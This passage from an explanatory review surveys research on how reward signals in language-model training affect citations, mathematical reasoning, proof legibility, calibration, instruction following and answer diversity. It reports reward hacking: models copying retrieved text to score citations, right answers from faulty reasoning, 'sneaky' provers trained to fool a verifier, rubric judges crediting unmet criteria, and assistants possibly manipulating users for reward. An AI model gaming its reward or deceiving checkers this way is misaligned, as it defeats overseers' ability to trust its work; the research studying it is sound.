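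Unlike a simple count of correct citations, the formula penalizes missing citations, but it doesn't measure what the report leaves out. If all citations are valid, the councillor's vague answer scores 1.00 and the useful one scores 0.92.

DR Tulu's main reward therefore came from rubrics, which Shao and colleagues updated during training. For each question, a language model searched the web and wrote initial criteria. At every training step, the agent wrote eight reports, and the language model compared them and proposed new criteria. Some rewarded useful information that only the better reports contained. Others penalized undesirable behavior, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations more accurate. The system discarded new criteria that gave all eight reports the same score and kept at most five of the rest, choosing those that best distinguished between the reports.

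DR Tulu's citations and depth both improved during reinforcement learning, which followed fine-tuning. Its citation accuracy on a science benchmark rose from 65.3 to 90.5. On a general research benchmark, its depth score rose from 35.3 to 44.5 and its comprehensiveness score from 36.3 to 44.2. Improving citations therefore doesn't have to reduce depth. But the rubrics could reward depth directly, so these results don't show what the citation reward would have done alone.

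Shao and colleagues also tested the citation reward by splitting one training run in two after 650 steps. Both copies continued to step 1,300 with the same settings, except that only one kept the citation reward.

| Benchmark | With citation reward | Without citation reward |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health) | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| ScholarQA (science) | 86.4 | 86.7 |
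| DeepResearchBench (general) | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

The average difference of 0.6 points is too small to suggest that the citation reward did much harm or good. The comparison has the matched control that most studies lack, but it includes only overall scores, so a loss of relevance could have offset a gain elsewhere. Both copies had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps and kept the rubrics, which may have prevented the copying that Pham and colleagues saw when support was the only reward.

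## What happens to mathematics when answers or proof steps are the reward?

Mathematics has some of the most accurate checks of any subject, from answer keys to proof checkers, but they don't cover everything mathematicians care about.

Suppose a solver must find the largest number of regions that can be made inside a circle by joining five points on its edge with straight lines. The solver might notice that one, two, three and four points give 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions, conclude that the number always doubles, and answer 16. The answer is right but the reasoning is wrong, because six points give 31 regions, not 32. Grading only the final answer would give this solution full marks.

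### Right answers with wrong reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind measured how often models get the right answer for the wrong reasons. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers.

One version of the model learned from final answers alone. With five worked examples in its prompt, it generated 96 solutions to each problem, then trained on those that ended in the right number. A second version learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people, and a third did the same before training on final answers. For each version, human annotators read solutions to 200 problems that it had answered correctly and marked the first step, if any, with a major mistake.

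At test time, each version again wrote 96 solutions for each problem. The researchers chose one solution per problem, either by majority vote on the final answer or with a reward model that predicted whether the answer was right.

| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Reasoning errors among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
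| Human solutions, then final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Final answers only | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Training on final answers gave nearly as many right answers as training on human solutions, but more of them came from faulty reasoning. Reasoning errors were 1.7 times as common when majority voting chose the answer and almost three times as common when the reward model did. In one problem, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubled six to get the right answer.

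The error rates are imprecise because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both annotators saw it, and 31.7% if one was enough. For the model trained on human solutions, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%.

Uesato and colleagues did not measure reasoning errors in the prompted model before its training, so the difference between the first two rows does not show that training did damage. The second and third rows follow one model before and after training on final answers. Its reasoning errors rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not statistically significant. It also answered more problems correctly, so the share of all problems with both a right answer and sound reasoning rose from about 69% to 70%.

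The reward model in the table also learned only from final answers. Every step of a training solution had the same label, which recorded whether the solution ended in the right number. Yet the model's predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, and with labels of the kind it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model could recognize a wrong step more easily than it could calculate the answer for itself. When they trained the prompted model against this reward model instead of the answer key, reasoning errors fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. The reward model was less accurate than the key about final answers, but its scores also reflected whether the steps were correct.

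Rewarding correct answers may work less well outside mathematics. A wrong step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, so the reward tends to favour sound reasoning too. Uesato and colleagues expect the link between reasoning and outcome to be weaker in other tasks. For example, an assistant rewarded for satisfying users might earn that reward by manipulating them.

### From final answers to olympiad proofs

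On harder problems, a model has more opportunity to guess an answer it can't justify. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 leading reasoning models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires detailed proofs. Such models already did very well on competitions like the AIME, where each answer is a single number, but the study found substantial limitations in their ability to write rigorous proofs. Because the study tested finished models, it isn't evidence that rewarding answers made their proofs worse.

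The gap soon narrowed, at least for the strongest models. Four months later, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also demands full proofs, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. That was enough for an unofficial gold medal. Research problems were harder. After the first official round of First Proof, a 2026 test organized by mathematicians, Scientific American described language models as useful but deeply flawed research assistants.

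One way to improve proofs is to reward the reasoning directly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a language model as a verifier that looks for faults in proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Such a verifier can report faults that don't exist, which would penalize correct proofs, so a second check examines its criticisms. The model that writes the proofs earns part of its reward by finding and fixing problems in its proofs before submitting them.

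The proof writer and the verifier then improve each other. As the writer produces proofs that are harder to judge, the developers use more computation to verify and label them automatically, then train a better verifier on those labels. They report strong results on competition mathematics. The verifier checks much more of a solution than an answer key does, but its judgments are more likely to be wrong.

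### Correct solutions that people can't follow

A solution can be entirely correct and still be very hard to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning, for example, mixed languages. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how readability changed when they trained a model only to get the right answer.

They worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and, like Uesato and colleagues, used grade-school word problems. The starting model had learned from various mathematical texts, including human-written solutions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a program to check only its final answer and applying a small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

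The model solved many more problems, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still right.

To measure this change, Kirchner and colleagues showed 75 human raters equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training, and gave them 45 seconds to decide whether each was correct. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments, including some on solutions from the alternative method described below. The raters became slower and less accurate as training progressed. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

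The decline is evidence that training did damage, because the researchers applied the same held-out measure to one model before and after training. They left out problems for which a model's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, so the remaining problems may have become harder as the model improved, which would make the raters' task harder too. But the solutions also became visibly incoherent, so harder problems can't explain the whole decline.

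The size of the decline depends partly on how the researchers measured readability. A long solution is harder to check in 45 seconds than in ten minutes, so raters with more time might have done better. Kirchner and colleagues describe accuracy under time pressure as only one of many possible measures.

### Training against a weaker reader

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to keep the solutions readable by rewarding the model, which they called the prover, for convincing a much weaker one, the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

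In each round of training, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover then tried to write solutions that the verifier would accept, correct ones in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers added these solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that had worked once was less likely to work again.

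Each solution's reward depended on how its verifier score compared with the group's average. Suppose the helpful prover writes three solutions to a problem.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 3 | +2 | +2 |
| Incorrect but convincing | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −2 | −3 | −1 |

A convincing solution, meaning one that scores above the average, earns the difference if it is correct and loses the difference if it is incorrect. Any solution below the average gets −1. In this example, the correct solution that the verifier couldn't follow does no better than the incorrect one. The sneaky role reverses the first two rewards, so a convincing solution earns the difference if it is incorrect and loses it if it is correct.

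The helpful prover's solutions became more accurate and easier for people to judge over successive rounds. By the end, raters judged them about as accurately as they judged the starting model's solutions. However, the prover's gain in correct answers was only about half the gain from training on correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

The raters' judgments are a good test of the method because they played no part in the reward. They suggest that text a small model can check is also easier for people to check. The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not by too much. When the verifier had used a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training was unstable and the solutions were poor. When it was as large as the prover, the answers were accurate but the solutions were hard to read. The researchers couldn't rule out that better training settings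 would have helped in both cases.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that counted the helpful prover's convincingness only if its solution was correct, and the sneaky prover's only if its solution was incorrect. With this reward, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles developed recognizably different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. They did not test these solutions on people.

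The size of the legibility tax is uncertain. The experiment used one set of easy problems with known answers, and the researchers could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but more readable. The prover also had to use the same text both to work out the answer and to explain it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes separating these jobs. One model trains only to find the correct answer, and a second learns to rewrite the solution so that a weaker model can check it, without changing the answer. If this works, developers could improve readability without making the solver less accurate.

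### What a formal proof leaves unchecked

A proof checker such as Lean checks every step of a proof, not just the final answer. If Lean accepts a proof that adds no new assumptions and has no gaps marked to fill in later, the formal theorem is true.

The formal theorem may still differ from the one its author had in mind. Suppose someone mistakenly requires a number to be both greater than 10 and less than 5. No such number exists, so Lean would accept a proof of any claim about it. A model rewarded for proving theorems that it also translates into Lean could earn the reward by translating them into easier ones. Developers can prevent this by having people write and check the formal statement first.

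Even when the formal theorem is right, the written proof that accompanies it can be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The claim is true because the left-hand side equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was asked to translate into Lean a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead. The two expressions differ at x = 0, where the original equals 1 and the faulty version equals −1. The model wrote a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, so anyone who treated a successful Lean check as confirmation of the written proof would have accepted a wrong proof.

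Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a far more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether certain equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It published a written proof and a Lean version. One lemma (an intermediate result) in the written proof bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem requires derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

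OpenAI's solution may still be correct. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who wants to use the written lemma can't rely on the Lean check, because it covered a weaker lemma.

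Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose, as a faithful translation requires, is harder than any problem a computer can solve in general. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often translations go wrong in practice. Their examples show that such errors occur, but they chose those examples to illustrate the problem and did not estimate an error rate.

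### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger collection of mathematics by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. Most results came from a fixed procedure that averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation.

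About 42% of the main results had Lean versions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers had to judge even the argument's correctness themselves. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

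Mathematicians disagreed about the quality of the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the papers he looked at and said they did a better job of citing other mathematicians.

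Such comments come from a few experts who read a few papers, so they can't show what share of the collection is unreadable. They are evidence of a gap between claimed correctness and readability, but not of damage. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, promised to improve the explanations and citations in future releases. Some of the writing may therefore be poor because OpenAI chose to publish the model's work without much editing.

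People did revise the manuscript of one of the most admired results to make it easier to read. The result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, wrote that a human who had produced the result would instantly receive a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

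A proof checker also doesn't check whether a theorem is new, whether its author has properly credited earlier work, or whether anyone needs it. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who works with Lean, read 30 of the manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered only seven of them relevant, and that only one had been formally verified. More than 8,000 mathematicians had already signed a statement criticizing OpenAI for rushing out the Navier–Stokes announcement without a proper write-up or citations of earlier research.

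Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *Slopocalypse*, a blog post about the release, that solving open problems is a proxy for gaining new understanding. Mathematicians earn credit for solutions, and a person who solves a famous problem has usually developed ideas that others can use. A model can produce a solution without anyone learning those ideas from it. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medalist at the Institute for Advanced Study, warns in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that as mathematicians rely more on AI, they risk losing direct experience of understanding mathematics. A correct and readable proof would not necessarily restore that experience.

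## Do calibration, instruction following and variety suffer too?

Training a model to pass a check can affect its general behavior as well as the design, relevance and readability of particular answers, even on requests unlike those it was trained on. The model may admit ignorance less often, misjudge its own accuracy, ignore instructions or find fewer ways to solve a problem.

### Admitting ignorance

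A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing the answer to a hard problem. A guess scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0, so guessing scores better on average however small the chance of being right.

Group relative policy optimization turns this difference into pressure to guess. Suppose the model attempts the problem ten times. It says it doesn't know five times and guesses five times, and one guess happens to be right. The average score is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the correct guess gets an advantage of +3. The other nine attempts each get −0.33, including the five in which the model said it didn't know.

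A penalty for errors can remove this incentive. If a wrong answer costs c and the chance of being right is p, then

average reward of a guess = p − c × (1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and the 10% guess now scores −0.8 on average. A penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 90%, which might suit medical questions.

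Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured what happens without such a penalty. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions, and rewarded correct answers. The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. The researchers tested the models on unanswerable questions before and after training.

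In one test question, consecutive positive integers are written on a blackboard. Someone erases one number, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem also stated that the numbers began with 1, which makes the erased number 7. Without that fact, the numbers could also run from 27 to 44, with 37 erased. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

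All four models declined unanswerable questions less often after training. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% before training and 8% afterwards. This change is harmful, but Tu and colleagues' comparison suggests that training on worked examples can have a similar effect without any reward.

Shi and colleagues' fix was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and reward "I don't know" on those. Another model had produced these versions by removing information or making it vague. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems, but didn't change on another mathematics benchmark. The smallest model still declined only 4% of those unanswerable word problems, and learned to decline reliably only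 when the share of unanswerable training problems was raised to 30%.

The repaired Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also declined to answer 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%. But the researchers tested accuracy only on mathematics, so the model may have started declining ordinary factual questions too.

The repair also leaves some incentive to guess, because "I don't know" still earns nothing on a problem that has an answer. The average reward for "I don't know" equals the chance that the problem is unanswerable. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly therefore gains by answering "I don't know" only if it estimates the chance that the problem is unanswerable at more than 10%. This trains the model to detect missing information, but not to answer "I don't know" when a well-posed problem is too hard.

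### Calibration

A model can give its best guess and state how confident it is instead of declining to answer. It is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on stated confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a term based on the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade probabilities. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, then

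Brier score = (q − c)²

reward = c − (q − c)²

A lower Brier score is better. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average Brier score is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The model's stated confidence affects only the first term, which is smallest when q = p. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Average reward if p = 10% | Average reward if p = 80% |
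|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 50% | −0.15 | 0.55 |
| 80% | −0.48 | 0.64 |
| 100% | −0.80 | 0.60 |

When the stated confidence equals p, the probability that the answer is right, the average reward is p − p × (1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also gets a higher reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The Brier term alone wouldn't ensure this, because a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get a perfect score.

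Some scoring rules fail in this combination. Under the logarithmic score, a model that gives an answer with a 10% chance of being right, and honestly reports 10% confidence, would earn 0.1 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.9 × ln 0.9, or about −0.23 on average. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded scoring rule that rewards honest confidence can avoid this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

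They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked facts it needed. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

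| Measure | Starting model | Trained on correctness | Trained on correctness and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Training on correctness alone improved calibration on HotpotQA and worsened it on other datasets. One would expect both results from a model that reports near-certainty every time, because its calibration error equals its share of wrong answers, which was 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other datasets. The error fell on HotpotQA because the model was right more often, but its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Training on mathematics similarly reduced calibration error from 0.39 to 0.26 on mathematics and raised it from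 0.45 to 0.49 elsewhere.

The damage outside HotpotQA is small and may depend on the prompt used to ask for confidence. The starting model and the model trained on correctness received different prompts. When the researchers prompted the trained model to analyze its uncertainty first, its error on the other datasets fell from 0.46 to 0.39, just below the starting model's 0.40.

The Brier term made a much larger difference than the prompt, with almost no loss of accuracy on the training task. It also led the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty, which lengthened the average HotpotQA answer from 92 tokens to 249. Skipping the analysis when answering cut this to 113 tokens and still gave a calibration error of 0.09. Outside the training task, the calibration error was 0.21, which is still too high to take the stated confidence literally. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same score but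 also uses confidence that the model states about its reasoning.

### Following instructions

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested whether models still follow instructions after training to solve mathematics problems. They added one to three instructions to each of 420 problems, such as answering in Chinese, using no commas or giving exactly three bullet points. A program checked whether each answer obeyed all of its instructions. The table shows results for four models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

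| Model | Followed all instructions, before | After | Mathematics accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 10.5% | 13.6% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 8.3% | 18.9% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 7.9% | 20.7% | 32.6% |

Compliance fell in every case, but three of the drops were only two, four and eight answers out of 420, which is well within chance. Qwen2.5-7B's drop of 23 answers is stronger evidence of damage. None of these models followed instructions well to begin with.

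The training reward did not depend on following such instructions, so any effect on compliance was a by-product of learning to solve problems. Fu and colleagues suspect that compliance suffers because long reasoning separates the instruction from the final answer. To test this, they trained another model several times with different limits on the length of its answers. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the share of answers that followed all instructions rose from 17.1% to 19.1%, but mathematics accuracy fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000, compliance fell to 14.3% and accuracy rose to 39.8%. The changes in compliance are again small, but they fit the explanation.

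In the simplest fix, which needs no training, the researchers repeated the instruction at the end of the model's reasoning, just before its final answer. Qwen3-32B then followed all instructions 59.3% of the time, up from 43.8%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a weaker model, barely improved at following instructions, and its share of correct answers fell from 51.9% to 30.0%. Developers can also reward instruction following during training, as *Tulu 3* did.

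Users may also want to control the reasoning itself, such as its language or length. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that even the best of the open reasoning models it tested followed such instructions less than 25% of the time. It tested only finished models, so this isn't evidence that training made them worse at following instructions.

### Training on mathematics and other abilities

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics can preserve or even improve other abilities. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Two others learned to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions, one with long reasoning and one without.

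| Test | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, no long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.3 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
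| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| Hallucination test (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The model trained by reinforcement learning improved on every test in the table. Both models trained by imitation got worse at programming, following instructions and all the other tests that need little reasoning. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast among more than 20 finished models, although those also differed in size, data and design.

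The likely reason is that reinforcement learning builds on answers the model already gives, while imitation trains it to reproduce another model's text. On the instruction-following test, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitation without long reasoning. The researchers also had the models write a resignation email and counted the tokens whose rank among the possible next tokens had changed from the starting model. The count was 14 after reinforcement learning and 158 for an imitator, which had begun to insert "Wait" and "Hmm" as if it were solving a problem.

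Some of the gains may reflect better formatting. The starting model's score of 10.0 on conversational questions is very low for a model of its size, and the model may have known many answers without giving them in the expected form. The tests also have right answers, so they don't measure changes in qualities such as relevance or good design.

The two studies of instruction following used different tasks and starting models, which helps explain their seemingly conflicting results. Fu and colleagues attached instructions to mathematics problems, where the model reasons at length before answering, while IFEval uses ordinary requests. In both studies, imitation did more harm than reinforcement learning. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's compliance fell from 16.0% to 7.9% after imitation and to 10.5% after reinforcement learning.

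### Solving fewer problems in many attempts

When a program can check every attempt, a developer can sample hundreds of answers and keep one that works. What matters then is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Training can raise the success rate of single attempts and still lower pass@k. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, it would almost certainly have solved both before training, and afterwards it can solve only the first.

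Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better in one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, the success rate in one attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the success rate within 256 attempts steadily fell.

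Idealized training with a pass/fail reward never makes correct answers to a problem less likely overall, but real training can, because it uses only a few samples per problem. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight samples has an 85% chance of containing no correct answer. The model learns nothing from such a group, but updates from other problems still change it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the losses fall mainly on problems the model rarely solves, because it can settle on a common wrong approach before it samples the rare correct one.

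Simple adjustments did not solve the problem. Yue and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem instead of 8, which helped slightly. Making the trained model's output more random also helped a little, but the model still fell short of the starting model. A KL penalty left success in one attempt about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

One objection is that with hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right number by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a version of pass@k that scores the reasoning as well as the answer, and argues that RLVR does promote correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues had themselves read solutions to 25 grade-school problems that the starting model rarely solved. The starting model produced at least one correct solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them, and the trained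 model did so for 23. That is a small sample, but they found the same crossover in code, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR can teach a model to solve new problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that trained models remain within the limits of their starting models. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), however, found that some problems the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. Pass@256 still fell when the model lost more problems than it gained. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so the starting model may already have been able to solve some of the apparently new problems on rare occasions.

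*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model has gained a new capability only if it solves a problem that its starting version could not solve in any number of attempts. No experiment can run an unlimited number of attempts, which helps explain why the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved. For a developer with a fixed number of attempts, a rise from one success in 100,000 to one in ten is just as useful whether or not it counts as a new capability.

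The findings are compatible if training lets the model solve some new problems but leaves it unable to solve some it could solve before. One remedy they suggest is to train on the problems the model finds hardest. When *Overtraining* limited updates to problems the model had failed in all eight samples, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its starting model at every number of attempts, but Huan and colleagues showed how much this kind of training can harm other abilities.

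## Can rubrics and model judges cover what the checks miss?

A program can't score relevance, depth or clarity, but a person can describe what she wants in a rubric, a list of criteria that usually carry weights. A language model, called a model judge, then grades the answer against the rubric. Together they can reward qualities that a test suite or a citation matcher leaves out. However, a rubric is still a partial check because it covers only the criteria on its list. A model judge also makes mistakes that a program comparing two numbers does not.

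### How a rubric becomes a reward

Someone first writes criteria for a particular prompt, or has a language model write them, and gives each one a weight. During training, the judge reads an answer and marks every criterion as met or not met. The answer earns the weight of each desirable criterion it meets and each undesirable one it avoids:

score = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

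Group relative policy optimization then compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt, just as it does with test results.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric from a medical training set for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, an injury in which a pull on the arm partly dislocates a small child's elbow. The table shows six of the rubric's 16 criteria in shortened form, with illustrative weights, along with two invented answers. The short answer gives only the ages. The long one adds headings, anatomy and advice on treatment, including the false claim that every case needs a plaster cast.

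| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the injury is most common from age 1 to 4 | 5 | Met | Met |
| Gives the peak as age 2 to 3 | 3 | Met | Met |
| Explains why older children are less at risk | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Leaves out unrelated details of treatment | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Has a section titled "Upper Age Limit" | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Contains the exact phrase "ligament laxity" | 1 | Not met | Met |
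| Score | 14 | 10/14 = 0.71 | 12/14 = 0.86 |

The long answer wins despite its false claim because none of the 16 criteria covers false statements in general. Suppose the rubric's author adds an undesirable criterion, "contains a medically incorrect statement", with a weight of 5. The short answer avoids it and now scores 15/19, or 0.79, while the long answer scores 12/19, or 0.63.

Gunjal and colleagues introduced this kind of training in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). Training on synthetic medical data improved their results on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Other researchers have since used rubric rewards for instruction following, creative writing, science, law and finance. The HealthBench gain is encouraging for tasks with no answer key, but HealthBench also grades by rubric, so it measures improvement only on criteria the physicians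 thought to list.

### Judges that give credit too easily

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, 2026) separates two reasons a rubric score can rise without a matching rise in quality. The judge may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet (a failure of accuracy), or the rubric may omit something important (a failure of coverage).

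They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as its judge and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers on the same criteria, but its grades were never used as rewards. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

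Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

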